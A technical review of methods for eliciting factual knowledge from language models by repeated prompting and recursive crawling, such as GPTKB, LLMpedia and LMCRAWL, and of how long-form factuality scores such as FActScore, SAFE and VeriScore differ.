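The first factor in the formula depends on what texts of that kind usually mention. In the collection that *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* examines, GPT-4.1 stated a gender for only about 22% of the 1.2 million persons. It could almost certainly have done so for the others, but biographies rarely state gender outright and convey it through pronouns instead. The model recorded religion mainly for bishops, rabbis, monks and other religious figures, and disability for people such as Paralympic athletes. By contrast, "notable work" and "notable for" are among the ten most frequent relations, with about 1.5 million and 980,000 triples. An encyclopedia entry is meant to explain why its subject is notable, so a model that follows the genre would be expected to state these relations often.

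Selection like this can distort any statistic based on the output. Among politicians with a stated gender, the collection has about three women for every man. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* attributes this to efforts to remove gender bias from the model. That may be part of the reason, but texts also mention a politician's gender more often when she is a woman, as in "the first woman to lead the party". Because the gender of most people is missing, the ratio could mean that the model knows of more female politicians or only that it mentions their gender more often.

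As Saeed and Razniewski (2026) also point out in *LLMPEDIA*, a companion paper about the encyclopedia's website, an omission doesn't prove that a model doesn't know a fact, but it doesn't prove that the model knows it either. In the GPT-4.1 collection, only 16% of "spouse" triples have a counterpart in the other direction. For the rest, the model names B as the spouse of A but does not mention A when it lists facts about B. If the model knew these missing facts and had only left them out, it should give them when asked directly. When asked for 100 of them, GPT-4.1 gave the expected name 9% of the time, gave no answer 13% of the time and otherwise gave a wrong name. Some of the original marriages may have been false, which would lower the score, but probably not to 9%. Most of these gaps therefore look like failures of recall, at least from B to A. To find out why a particular fact is missing,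 a researcher has to ask the model for it directly.

### One engineer, a hundred lists

The lists that Hu and colleagues obtained for Vannevar Bush show how much a single answer can vary. The run that became part of GPTKB returned 41 triples, more than ten of which were absent from Wikidata. These included his affiliation with the US government, the number of his children and the statement that he invented the concept of hypertext. The absent triples are hard to count exactly because the model names relations differently from Wikidata and uses longer phrases for objects.

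These additions vary in quality. The number of children was wrong by one. The statement about hypertext gives Bush too much credit, since he described the memex in 1945 and Ted Nelson coined the word two decades later. A triple missing from a reference may be a fact that its editors never entered or a mistake that they would have rejected.

Of the 100 repeats of this request, 52 gave short lists of about 21 triples (standard deviation 1) and 32 gave longer lists averaging 38 (standard deviation 6). The 41 triples in GPTKB fit the longer group. Another ten runs produced output that the program could not read. Hu and colleagues do not describe the remaining six or explain why the lengths fall into two groups. An early choice, such as how finely to divide up his career, may set the level of detail for the rest of the list.

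The 52 short lists contained 1,116 triples, of which only 79 were distinct. Each distinct triple appeared in about 14 lists on average, and an average list contained about a quarter of the distinct triples. The average overlap between two lists was 0.67, but it would have been only about 0.27 if all 79 triples had been equally likely to appear. Some triples therefore appeared in almost every list, and many others only occasionally. The comparison counts only exact matches, so it treats two wordings of one fact as different triples. The true overlap is therefore higher than 0.67, and the number of distinct facts is below 79.

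### Pooling repeated answers

Since the occasional triples differ from run to run, an obvious remedy is to ask many times and combine the lists. If a triple has probability $p$ of appearing in one run, and the runs are independent, the probability that it appears at least once in $n$ runs is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

A triple that appears in 5% of runs has a 40% chance of turning up at least once in ten runs and a 99% chance in a hundred. The odds are the same whether the triple is right or wrong, so pooling runs collects rare errors as well as rare facts.

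Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, measured the effect on a larger scale. They had GPT-4.1-mini list facts about ancient Babylon, starting with King Hammurabi and then moving to the entities it named. They did this ten times at temperature 0, where a model should always choose the most likely token. The outputs still differed, as they often do with commercial models. The number of triples about Hammurabi ranged from 14 to 40, and the overlap between lists also varied. The longest list contained all 14 triples from the shortest, but two other lists, of 33 and 17 triples, had only three in common. For the goddess Ereshkigal, though, most runs shared the same ten triples.

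An average run produced about 11,700 triples on the whole topic. The ten runs together produced this many distinct ones:

| Found in at least | Distinct triples |
|---|---|
| 1 run | 53,320 |
| 2 runs | 20,859 |
| 3 runs | 12,738 |
| 10 runs | 1,160 |

Pooling the triples from all runs yields more than four times as many as one run, but about 61% of the pooled triples appear in only one run. Some of those are new facts, some are rewordings and some are presumably inventions. Giordano and Razniewski did not check their accuracy, so the proportions are unknown. Differences between runs also add up in a procedure like theirs, because a run that never names an entity can't go on to list facts about it.

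They recommend keeping only triples that appear in at least three runs. The result is about as large as a single run and costs ten times as much, but it is more stable. Stable triples can still be false, since a model can repeat the same wrong number of children every time. The filter also works against obscure subjects, where open-ended elicitation has most to offer, because the runs agreed much less on entities that Wikidata lacks than on popular ones. Cost is a more serious obstacle for long articles. Saeed and Razniewski generated each article only once, in a project that had already cost about $3,500 in fees.

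Deliberately adding randomness made little difference. The exact overlap in named entities between two runs was 0.33 at temperature 0 and 0.32 at temperature 1, where the program samples from the model's probabilities. A researcher who wants more variety probably has to change the prompt.

### Relations that nobody asked for

When the model was free to choose relations, it produced some that a test based on Wikidata could not have contained. Hu and colleagues found 342,000 triples about historical significance, 84,000 about art style and 24,000 about people's hobbies, and report that Wikidata has no property for any of the three. Hobbies are a good example of availability bias because they are ordinary biographical facts that such a test would miss.

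An open-ended prompt can also bring out material that few people would have thought to test a language model on. GPT-4.1 listed more than 30,000 names of image files showing people's signatures, and a similar number for the covers of albums and other works. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* takes this as a sign that the model memorised file names from sources such as Wikipedia. Some of the names may be invented, since a plausible file name is easy to produce. The triples collected from GPT-4.1 also mention 1753 and 1758 far more often than other years of the 18th century. Most of the triples that mention these two years give the year when a plant or animal species was first described, and Carl Linnaeus published his founding works of botanical and zoological naming in those years.

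Other generated relations are too vague to be of much use. GPTKB's entry for Vienna has 58 statements, dominated by "famous for", whose objects range from Sigmund Freud to the Vienna Coffee Festival. The statements appear to be correct, but "famous for" leaves it unclear whether Freud lived, worked or died there. "Historical significance" is similarly vague, and it is hard to imagine evidence that would refute a statement that uses it.

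The freedom also makes the output harder to count, because the model can give the same relation several names. GPT-4o-mini used 788,000 different relation names, including "instanceOf", "isA" and "InstanceOf", which all mean the same thing. Automatic merging reduced the number only to 567,000.

### Changing the writer's viewpoint

If a model writes what texts of a certain kind usually mention, having it write from a different viewpoint should change what it mentions. Saeed and Razniewski tested this by giving their models a persona, a short instruction about the viewpoint to adopt. They told the left-leaning persona to emphasise structural inequality and marginalised perspectives, the conservative one to emphasise institutional continuity and traditional values, and the neutral one to prefer evidence and avoid advocacy. They tried each persona with three models on three topics: the US civil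 rights movement, Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia and ancient Babylon. This produced about 27,000 articles. The persona applied at every stage, so it could affect the section headings and the choice of further subjects as well as the prose.

To measure the effect, for each combination of model and topic they took 30 subjects that all three personas had written about and counted words from 24 fixed lists, such as terms critical of colonialism. Of 648 comparisons, 37 showed a significant difference after a strict correction for the number of tests. On Dutch colonisation, left-leaning articles used words from the list with "exploitation", "plunder" and "dispossession" 5.6 more times per 1,000 words than conservative ones. On civil rights, the left-leaning persona gave more space to Malcolm X and the organiser Bayard Rustin, and the conservative one to Abraham Lincoln and Congress.

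Part of this is probably the model repeating words from the instructions. The left-leaning instruction contains "marginalized" and "equity", and the conservative one contains "traditional", "heritage" and "stability", all of which are on the lists for general political vocabulary. The results for colonial vocabulary and named people are more convincing, because the instructions don't contain those words or names.

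The personas also changed the structure of some articles. GPT-5-mini's articles on the same subject had almost no section headings in common between two personas, while Llama-3.3-70B mostly reused the same headings. The facts could still be similar. GPT-5-mini's three articles on the Malay people all cover their Austronesian origins, the sultanates of Malacca and Aceh, and contact with the Dutch East India Company. But the left-leaning version contains 13 words from the left-leaning lists, and the neutral version contains only 2.

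Precision differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between any two personas with the same model and topic, and Saeed and Razniewski conclude that a persona changes the content of an article but not how often its claims are right. They measure precision as the share of supported claims among those that Wikipedia either supports or refutes, which leaves out the claims that Wikipedia does not settle. The share of unsettled claims varied considerably more. For the model DeepSeek-V3 on ancient Babylon, it was 20.0% with the conservative persona and 33.5% with the neutral one, while Wikipedia supported about 79% and 64% of all claims, respectively. This gap does not show that a neutral tone makes a model less accurate, because the personas may have led the model to different subjects, some of which Wikipedia covers less fully. But a persona can evidently change how much of the output a fact-checker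 can confirm, even when it hardly changes the number of demonstrable errors.

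## Can open-ended prompting map a model's whole store of facts?

A prompt about Vannevar Bush mostly brings out facts about Vannevar Bush, so a wider view of a model's knowledge requires prompts about more entities. Choosing those entities by hand would reintroduce availability bias. Recursive elicitation, or crawling, instead takes them from the model's answers. If the model lists MIT as Bush's employer, the program sends a prompt about MIT, then prompts about the people and places in that answer, and so on. Some crawls run to millions of prompts.

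*Epistemic Twins* (2026), a position paper by Razniewski and colleagues, presents crawling as a third way to study language models. Benchmarks measure performance on tasks that researchers define, and mechanistic interpretability traces outputs back to particular weights. Both require researchers to know in advance what they are looking for. The paper proposes first building an "epistemic twin", a large, human-readable approximation of everything the model holds to be true, and deciding afterwards what to look for in it. Whether a crawl fits this description depends on how much of the model's knowledge it reaches and whether a second crawl would produce the same result.

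### How a crawl works

A crawl needs a starting entity, the seed, and a queue of entities that are waiting for a prompt. At first the queue holds only the seed. The program then repeats four steps:

1. Take the first entity from the queue and ask the model for facts about it.
2. Store the facts and collect the names that appear in them.
3. Discard phrases that do not name an entity, such as "engineer" or "1890", and names that the crawl has already met.
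4. Add the remaining names to the end of the queue.

Because new names go to the end of the list, the program processes every entity one step from the seed before those two steps away. Computer scientists call this breadth-first search, and entities at the same distance form a layer. Hu and colleagues started from Bush and reached MIT in one step, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three.

Suppose each entity adds $m$ new ones to the queue on average. As long as $m$ is above 1, each layer is larger than the one before. The queue can empty only after $m$ falls below 1, when most of the names in the model's answers are ones the program has already seen. If the filter in step 3 lets through rewordings of old names, the model can supply "new" entities forever. If the filter wrongly rejects a name, the crawl may also lose everything it could have reached only through that name.

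### Asking for the relations first

Cohen and colleagues built an early crawler, LMCRAWL, which splits the request for facts into several small prompts, most of which include a few worked examples. Given Alan Turing, for example, it first prompts GPT-3 for other names for him and then for the relations that apply to him, such as "educated at". To find more facts, it rewords each relation in up to three ways and prompts for the object with each wording. To limit errors, it keeps an object only if at least two wordings produced it.

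The program also has to let the model decline to answer. Cohen and colleagues looked for facts in Wikidata that GPT-3 got wrong, such as the birthplace of the footballer Ferydoon Zandi, and used questions about them, with the answer "Don't know", as five of the ten worked examples in the prompt. These examples don't identify the other facts the model lacks, but they show that declining is acceptable.

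Cohen and colleagues used 140 seed entities, 20 for making design choices and 120 for the final evaluation. The evaluation set included 100 entities from 25 categories, such as scientists, paintings and foods, some well documented and others obscure. The other 20 were household names such as Aristotle and Lionel Messi. Precision here is the share of all triples that a person or an automated Google search confirmed, so an unconfirmed triple counts as wrong.

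On the 100 mixed seeds, LMCRAWL's precision was 83.3% for facts about the seed itself and 82.0% when the crawl went one step further. A simpler version, without the rewordings and the "Don't know" examples, scored 54.6% and 43.4%. On the household names, LMCRAWL scored 91.5% and 90.9%. The true figures for the longer crawls may be slightly higher, because 22% of a sample of triples that the Google search rejected were true, while only 4.1% of those it accepted were wrong.

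The results on the 20 design seeds show what each component added:

| Version | Precision | Confirmed facts per seed |
|---|---|---|
| Relations and objects only | 77.5% | 12.5 |
| With "Don't know" examples | 82.9% | 10.2 |
| With "Don't know" and reworded relations | 80.9% | 12.7 |
| With "Don't know" and alternative names | 80.6% | 12.2 |
| All components | 88.3% | 13.0 |

The "Don't know" examples raised precision but reduced the number of facts found, and either kind of rewording recovered most of the loss. Using both kinds also improved precision, perhaps because requiring two wordings to agree works better when there are more wordings. The smaller differences may be due to chance, since precision varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 17 points for most versions.

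LMCRAWL is expensive because it needs many prompts. An entity with ten relations, each in four wordings and under up to four names, could need 160 prompts for the objects alone. Cohen and colleagues stopped after two rounds because of the cost, and because a mistaken entity becomes the subject of further prompts and can lead to more mistakes. They also couldn't calculate recall, the share of GPT-3's stored facts that the crawl found, because nobody has a complete list of those facts. They reported the number of confirmed facts instead.

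### One prompt per entity

For GPTKB, Hu and colleagues replaced this procedure with a single request for triples. Their early crawls drifted into translations and vocabulary, because the objects of triples can be phrases of any kind. Existing name-recognition software did not solve the problem, since it relies on the surrounding sentence and a crawl supplies only a phrase. They therefore had GPT-4o-mini itself separate names from other phrases, in batches.

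OpenAI's batch service let Hu and colleagues submit up to a million entities at once. The crawl covered ten layers in 27 hours and produced 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities, or roughly 35 triples per entity. It cost $3,500, including trial runs. They estimated the cost at about $0.0001 per correct triple, compared with $0.01 to $0.15 in earlier automated projects.

The program sends each prompt separately, so the model has no record of how it named a relation the last time. To merge duplicates, Hu and colleagues sorted the relation names by frequency and compared each one with all the more frequent ones. The comparison uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a phrase, and gives a similarity of at most 1. A relation $r$ that occurs $f(r)$ times merges into its closest match if their similarity exceeds

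$$1.4 \times \frac{\log f(r)}{\log f_{\max}}$$

where $f_{\max}$ is the frequency of the most common relation. The threshold can't go below 0.75 or above 0.95. The most common relation, "instanceOf", occurs about 3 million times, so a relation with more than about 25,000 uses needs a similarity of 0.95, and one with fewer than about 3,000 needs only 0.75. Rare names therefore disappear more easily. The same procedure, applied to the names for kinds of entity, reduced 103,000 of them to 4,715.

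Merging can also introduce errors. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* found that the later version of GPTKB merged "founder" with "founder of", which point in opposite directions. A false triple in a finished knowledge base may therefore come from the clean-up rather than the model.

That later version, *GPTKB v1.5*, used GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models available in mid-2025. The crawl took 18 days, cost $14,136, again covered ten layers, and yielded 100 million triples about 6.1 million entities. It found twice as many entities as the first crawl but only 16 triples for each, so the total number of triples was almost the same. The similar totals do not mean that the two models store the same number of facts, because the number of entities depends on when the researchers stopped, and the number of triples per entity depends partly on how long a list the model writes.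 A bigger crawl may also be unaffordable. Hu and colleagues estimated that one with GPT-4o would cost about $825,000, assuming that a model's knowledge grows in proportion to its size.

### Articles whose links fill the queue

In LLMpedia, the encyclopedia by Saeed and Razniewski, the model writes an article about each entity, and the links in the article supply the next names. These names pass through three filters. The first removes differences in capitals and punctuation, so that "U.S." and "US" become one name, and drops names already collected. In the second, the model judges whether each name deserves an article, excluding "engineer" but keeping "Office of Scientific Research and Development". The third looks for different names with similar embeddings, such as "Deutschland" and "Germany". If the embeddings are similar enough, the model compares the opening words of the two articles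 and decides whether the names refer to the same thing.

| | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles written | 1,008,947 | 120,139 | 120,100 |
| Links in the articles | 70.2 million | 6.5 million | 9.8 million |
| Links that entered the filters | 12.5 million | 2.0 million | 4.3 million |
| Left after the first filter | 2.29 million | 859,000 | 1.25 million |
| Left after the second | 1.65 million | 444,000 | 684,000 |
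| Left after the third | 1.12 million | 396,000 | 499,000 |
| Added to the queue | 1.06 million | 396,000 | 498,000 |

Of GPT-5-mini's 70.2 million links, 12.5 million entered the filters. The main reason is probably that the program had processed the links of only 174,100 articles when the run ended. Saeed and Razniewski instead attribute the drop to the merging of repeated mentions, but the 12.5 million links amount to 72 for each processed article, close to the average of 70 across the whole encyclopedia, and the figures for the other two models match in the same way. They calculate that 1.5% of all GPT-5-mini's links led to a new subject, but the share is 8.5% among the links that entered the filters.

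The filters also make mistakes. If two places are both written as "Dresden", the first filter treats the second place as a repeat and keeps only one entry. With Llama, nearly half of the second filter's rejections, about 270,000, occurred because the program could not read the output, so some of the rejected names presumably deserved an article.

### Does a crawl ever finish?

Neither version of GPTKB emptied its queue, nor did any of LLMpedia's three runs. In LLMpedia, between 84% and 91% of each model's subjects never had their links followed. GPT-5-mini's article on Bush added 58 subjects, and the next five layers added about 40, 17, 8, 6 and 5 new subjects per article. Although this number fell, it stayed well above 1, so the crawl was still growing when it ran out of budget.

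Giordano and Razniewski tested whether a crawl can finish by limiting it to narrow topics. They used GPTKB's prompts but told the model to return nothing for entities outside the topic, and they stopped any crawl still running after 96 hours.

| Topic and model | Finished | Entities | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Big Bang Theory* (TV series), GPT-4.1-mini | 10 of 10 | 163 | 11 |
| DAX 40 (German share index), GPT-4.1-mini | 10 of 10 | 274 | 8 |
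| Ancient Babylon, GPT-4.1-mini | 10 of 10 | 1,670 | 20 |
| Ancient Babylon, gpt-oss-120b | 2 of 2 | 960 | 23 |
| Ancient Babylon, Llama 3.3 70B | 2 of 2 | 737 | 21 |
| Ancient Babylon, Llama 4 Scout | 0 of 2 | 440,000 | 25 |
| Ancient Babylon, DeepSeek-R1 | 0 of 2 | 190,000 | 24 |
| Ancient Babylon, Teuken 7B | 0 of 2 | 5,199 | 6 |

The crawls that did not finish were mostly adding invalid or irrelevant entities. Llama 4 Scout produced Wikidata identification numbers as entities, many of them invented, and went off topic to Iraq's central bank, founded in 1947. DeepSeek-R1 accepted "section of Babylon" as a name. Teuken kept adding syllables to a king's name, as in "Nabu-mukin-zeri-mu-mu-mu", and each longer version counted as a new entity. Llama 4 Scout's 440,000 entities therefore do not show that it has more knowledge of Babylon than GPT-4.1-mini.

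The language of the prompt mattered too. With GPT-4.1-mini, the Babylon crawl finished in seven of ten languages but not in Italian, German or French. In those three, the model kept producing slight variations on names it had already used, such as "governo di Elam durante il periodo babilonese" (government of Elam during the Babylonian period) after "governo di Elam". The amount of text in a language does not explain the difference, because the crawls in English, Russian and Spanish all finished. Giordano and Razniewski ran most languages only once, so some of the failures may be bad luck.

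These results show that a crawl can end, at least for some models and small topics, but not that a finished crawl has found all the model's facts about the topic. A crawl ends when the model's answers stop leading to new names. For Babylon, that happened at 737 entities with one model and at about 1,670 with another.

### Would a second crawl find the same things?

Across the ten Babylon runs by Giordano and Razniewski, the number of entities was fairly stable, with a mean of 1,670 and a standard deviation of 202. The names varied much more. The exact overlap between runs was 0.33, meaning that only a third of all the names from two runs appeared in both. For two runs of about the same length, roughly half of the names in each also appeared in the other.

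Some of these differences are only differences in wording. When Giordano and Razniewski also accepted names with nearly identical embeddings, 58% of a run's entities had a match in another run. They also took a sample of 20 entities that appeared in the first run but not in the second and looked for the reason:

- In 10 cases, the second run had never reached the entity whose facts led to the missing one.
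- In 5 cases, the entity was there under a slightly different name, such as "Marduk" instead of "God Marduk".
- In 3 cases, the model had described the right entity but left out the relation that led to the missing one.
- In 2 cases, the second run had the phrase but did not classify it as a named entity.

None of these reasons suggests that the model lacked the knowledge in the second run. One of the ten entities that the second run never reached is Tushratta, a king of Mitanni. The model's weights were the same in both runs, so if it could describe him in the first, it could presumably have described him in the second if the program had prompted it to.

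Giordano and Razniewski then varied the conditions of the Babylon crawl one at a time. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of the number of entities divided by the mean.

| What changed | Spread | Exact overlap | Close matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repeated runs) | 0.12 | 0.33 | 58% |
| Seed | 0.10 | 0.33 | 58% |
| Temperature 1 instead of 0 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 57% |
| Model | 0.43 | 0.27 | 50% |
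| Language, after translation into English | 0.90 | 0.06 | 28% |

Starting the Babylon crawl from the obscure goddess Tashmetum instead of King Hammurabi made no more difference than running it again. This supports Hu and colleagues' assumption that their choice of Vannevar Bush as a seed did not matter. But the Babylon crawls finished, so they had time to move away from the seed. A general crawl that stops early may still overrepresent topics close to its seed, which for Bush are American science and government.

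Language had by far the largest effect. Among the crawls that finished, the Turkish one found 412 entities and the Russian one found 6,016. Automatic translation probably hides some matches, because a Babylonian name can have several English spellings. Even so, a crawl in English poorly predicts what the same model would state in Turkish.

As with triples, keeping only the entities that several runs share makes the result more stable. Giordano and Razniewski formed three groups of three runs and kept the entities that appeared in every run of a group. The share of close matches between groups rose to 75%, but each group retained only 564 to 689 entities, well under half the number from a single run.

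### Different knowledge or different paths?

In LLMpedia, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B each started from the same subject, Vannevar Bush. Saeed and Razniewski compared the first 120,000 subjects from each model and found only 20,417 in all three lists, which is 7.3% of the roughly 280,000 distinct subjects and about 17% of each list. They conclude that the models' knowledge differs, and argue that chance can't explain the result because in Giordano and Razniewski's experiments a new seed changed the output no more than a repeated run did.

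That argument doesn't work, because although changing the seed added little to the differences between runs, those differences were already large. Two runs of the same model had an exact overlap of 0.33, not much higher than the 0.27 for runs of different models. Part of that gap comes from the lengths of the lists. A list of 737 entities and a list of 1,670 can't overlap by more than 0.44, even if the longer one contains every name in the shorter.

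Because the LLMpedia runs ended early, their crawls were even more likely to follow different paths. If one model's article on MIT links to a physicist and another's links to an economist, the two crawls continue in different directions, and both end before they can return to what they missed. The models also differed in how many links they wrote, from 52 per article for DeepSeek to 81 for Llama, and in how they applied the filters.

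The subjects suggest the same. Wikipedia had articles on 71 to 72% of the subjects sampled from each model's list. The subjects that all three models wrote about make up only a sixth of each list, so most of the subjects with articles must have been missed by at least one model. All three models were very probably trained on Wikipedia, so they should know something about many of the subjects they never reached. The models surely differ in what they know, but the 7.3% doesn't measure how much. To measure that, one would need a second run of the same length by the same model as a baseline, or one could ask each model about the subjects that only the others found.

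### What the crawls contain

Although GPTKB v1.5 is an incomplete crawl, it has about 2,000 times as many facts as LAMA, a conventional probe, and is comparable in size to DBpedia, a knowledge base taken from Wikipedia. People make up about 19% of GPTKB's entities, followed by films and companies at about 2% each. In Wikidata, the largest group is scholarly articles, at 38%, and people account for 10%.

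*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* also sorted a sample of 1,000 entities by field. It classified 60% as humanities, 24% as arts and only 0.2% as science, and described this imbalance as a knowledge gap in the model. The filter for named entities is a more likely cause, because it admits novelists and albums but excludes general concepts such as photosynthesis. A crawl will therefore contain little science however much the model knows.

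The skew by nationality is harder to dismiss. In GPTKB v1.5, 31.5% of the nationalities are American and 12.4% are British. Only 3.6% are Indian and about 1% are Chinese, although India and China each have nearly a fifth of the world's population. Of the cities with a recorded country, 32% are in the United States. World population is a crude comparison because the collection includes dead and fictional people, but Hu and colleagues found that the first GPTKB was also more biased towards English-speaking countries than Wikidata. They suspect that the training text was mostly English. The prompts were also in English, which may have made the imbalance worse.

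English accounts for 91.5% of the text in version 1.5, and the rest is spread over many languages. The material in other languages forms fairly closed clusters. Only 22.6% of the paths that lead from an English entity to a non-English one ever return to English, and for Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew the figure is below 10%. An English crawl seems to enter these clusters at a few points and may miss much of what they contain.

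The counts of men and women can be misleading. Version 1.5 records 196,000 people and characters as female and 168,000 as male, which the audit treats as evidence that GPT-4.1's knowledge covers more women than men. The first GPTKB also had a female majority, with 15,000 female entries and 8,000 male ones. But when Hu and colleagues classified its people by first name, which does not depend on whether the model stated a gender, 47% were men and 37% were women. Men may well outnumber women in version 1.5 too, since GPT-4.1 left out the gender of most people.

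Dates are more informative. Version 1.5 contains 2.7 million triples with a date, and their number drops sharply around June 2024, when OpenAI says the model's training data ends. It includes 232 deaths from 2024, with fewer than 20 from June onward. For GPT-4o-mini, the drop comes after 2023, which also fits its official cutoff. A crawl can therefore help estimate the training cutoff of a model whose developer hasn't published it. The estimate is only rough because the counts for GPT-4.1 peak in 2020 and decline from then on, presumably since people keep writing about events for years afterward.

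### Why the end of a crawl is not the edge of knowledge

A crawl that stops because the money has run out is incomplete, but Giordano and Razniewski suggest a rule for estimating which topics it has finished. Their topics took at most about 20 layers to finish, so if a general crawl stops at layer $n$, every topic it had reached by layer $n - 20$ should be complete. By this rule, no topic in either version of GPTKB is certain to be complete, because both stopped at layer 10. LLMpedia's longest run reached only layer 6. The rule may be too strict, since the share-index crawls needed only 8 layers and a general crawl can enter a topic at many points at once. It also fails for any model that produces endless variations on a name.

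Even when a crawl finishes, the differences between runs allow a rough estimate of what is missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, then checking how many in a second catch carry a mark. If two catches of $n_1$ and $n_2$ fish have $k$ in common, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{k}$$

Two Babylon crawls each found 1,670 entities, with about 830 in common, which gives an estimated total of roughly 3,400, twice what either crawl found. This estimate is crude. Counting different spellings of a name as separate entities inflates it, but it is also biased downward because well-known entities turn up in almost every run and obscure ones rarely do.

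A crawl may also miss some facts no matter how often it is repeated, because it can find an entity only if the model mentions that entity while describing something else. A village's entry will usually name its region, but the region's entry has no room for every village, and models often leave out the reverse of a fact they have stated. So the model may hold many facts about a village that never enters the queue. The crawler would also discard any fact that isn't about a named entity, such as the boiling point of water.

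Researchers could find out what a crawl has missed more directly by testing the model on names from another source, such as Wikidata or another model's crawl, than by extending the crawl. They would ask about the names that the model's own crawl never reached. If the model can describe most of them correctly, the crawl missed much of the model's knowledge.

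## How are the claims in generated text checked?

Researchers check free text by splitting it into atomic claims, retrieving evidence for the claims, and judging whether the evidence supports each one. The best-known version of this method is *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), and most later systems change one or more of its steps. Different choices at these steps can change the score of the same text by 20 percentage points or more.

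### Splitting the text

An atomic claim is a short statement that carries one piece of information. "Marie Curie was a physicist born in Warsaw in 1867" contains three: her profession, her birthplace and her year of birth. Min and colleagues found whole sentences too coarse to check as single units. In biographies written by ChatGPT, sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and about 40% mixed supported and unsupported claims. A single verdict on a mixed sentence would have to be "wrong" or something vague like "partly supported".

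A language model usually splits the text into claims, and it can produce claims that make no sense alone, such as "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford". SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) therefore rewrites each claim to stand by itself. It also drops claims irrelevant to the prompt. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) avoids the rewriting by showing the model each sentence along with up to three sentences before it and one after.

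VeriScore also extracts only verifiable claims, which describe one event or state with the details needed to identify it, and ignores advice, opinion and fiction. FActScore and SAFE try to check everything in a text, even statements such as "3.2 is a number". Three raters compared VeriScore's lists of claims with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements.

Some statements cannot be split into separate claims without losing part of their meaning. Song and colleagues give the example of a 1968 karate title that "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A checker can confirm the title and the reputation separately without confirming that the title solidified the reputation. The splitting also varies from run to run. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, scored the same responses twice with VeriScore and got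 identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the responses.

### Finding evidence and judging it

FActScore retrieves passages from Wikipedia and has a second language model, the judge, decide whether each claim is true. SAFE runs five Google searches per claim by default. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that SAFE takes 28 minutes and costs about $0.49 per response. Their method, BAFE, checks each claim against a Wikipedia page and searches Google only if the page does not support the claim. It takes 7 minutes and costs $0.07 per response. *VeriFastScore* (2025) speeds up VeriScore by merging its separate steps.

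In the audit of LLMpedia's articles, the judge, OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1-nano, extracts at most ten claims from each article, although ChatGPT's much shorter biographies contained about 35 each. The judge selects the claims and is instructed to skip vague statements, so the sample may favour claims that are easy to check. The program retrieves evidence using only the subject's name, so the article's wording can't bias the search towards pages that support it. But a general page about the subject may not address a specific claim.

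The methods also differ in the verdicts they allow. Song and colleagues began with three verdicts, but the evidence contradicted only 9 of the 320 claims in their study and left 135 unsettled, so they merged both groups into "unsupported". Saeed and Razniewski keep refuted and unverifiable claims separate in LLMpedia. In their prompt, they instruct the judge never to treat missing evidence as a refutation. A program also changes "refuted" verdicts to unverifiable when the explanation only mentions missing evidence, which affected 2.3% of the initial refutations.

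| Method | Claims | Evidence | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (2023) | All | Wikipedia | Supported or not |
| SAFE (2024) | All relevant ones, rewritten | Several Google searches per claim | Supported or not |
| VeriScore (2024) | Verifiable ones | One Google search per claim | Supported or not |
| BAFE (2025) | All | Wikipedia, then one Google search | Supported or not |
| LLMpedia (2026) | Up to ten per article | Wikipedia, or up to three other web pages | Supported, refuted or unverifiable |

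### From verdicts to scores

Suppose a text has $N$ claims, of which $n_s$ are supported, $n_r$ refuted and $n_u$ unverifiable. Saeed and Razniewski calculate

$$\text{precision} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_r} \qquad\qquad \text{true rate} = \frac{n_s}{N}$$

FActScore and VeriScore also report precision, but they divide by all $N$ claims, including the unverifiable ones, so their figure corresponds to LLMpedia's true rate. A model can therefore have a precision of nearly 100% in one study and 60% in another even if it is equally accurate in both.

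Neither ratio penalises brevity. A model that writes one safe sentence about each person can score 100%. SAFE's authors addressed this with a measure called F1@K, which VeriScore adopted. It sets a number $K$ of supported claims that a complete answer should contain, and gives no extra credit beyond that:

$$R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{n_s}{K}\right) \qquad\qquad F_1@K = \frac{2 P R_K}{P + R_K}$$

Here $P$ is $n_s / N$, with unverifiable claims in the denominator, and the score is 0 if no claim is supported.

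These measures can differ widely for a single article. One LLMpedia article, written by GPT-5-mini, covers the Annual Meeting of the ACL, the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Saeed and Razniewski report that Wikipedia supported four of the ten claims checked, refuted none and left six unsettled. Evidence from other websites supported five of those six. The table adds F1@K with $K = 20$, a value that Amatya and colleagues used for biographies. This score is only illustrative, because an audit of ten claims cannot reach full recall at that value.

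| | Wikipedia only | Wikipedia and other websites |
|---|---|---|
| Supported / refuted / unverifiable | 4 / 0 / 6 | 9 / 0 / 1 |
| Precision | 100% | 100% |
| True rate | 40% | 90% |
| Recall at 20 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| F1@20 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

The article is the same in both columns. With Wikipedia alone, the perfect precision rests on four claims, and a single refuted claim would have reduced it to 80%. The true rate of 40% describes the article no better, because it counts as failures five claims that were correct according to other sources. A reader learns more from the three counts, together with the source of the evidence, than from either percentage.

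### When the reference is incomplete

Comparing generated text with a knowledge base such as Wikidata makes this problem worse. If the knowledge base gives a person's birth year as 1890 and the model writes 1891, at least one of them is wrong, because a person has only one birth year. But an award that the knowledge base doesn't list may still be real. Marking every unmatched triple as wrong is only reliable if the knowledge base is complete. Every hobby in the first GPTKB would count as an error under that rule, since Wikidata has no property for hobbies.

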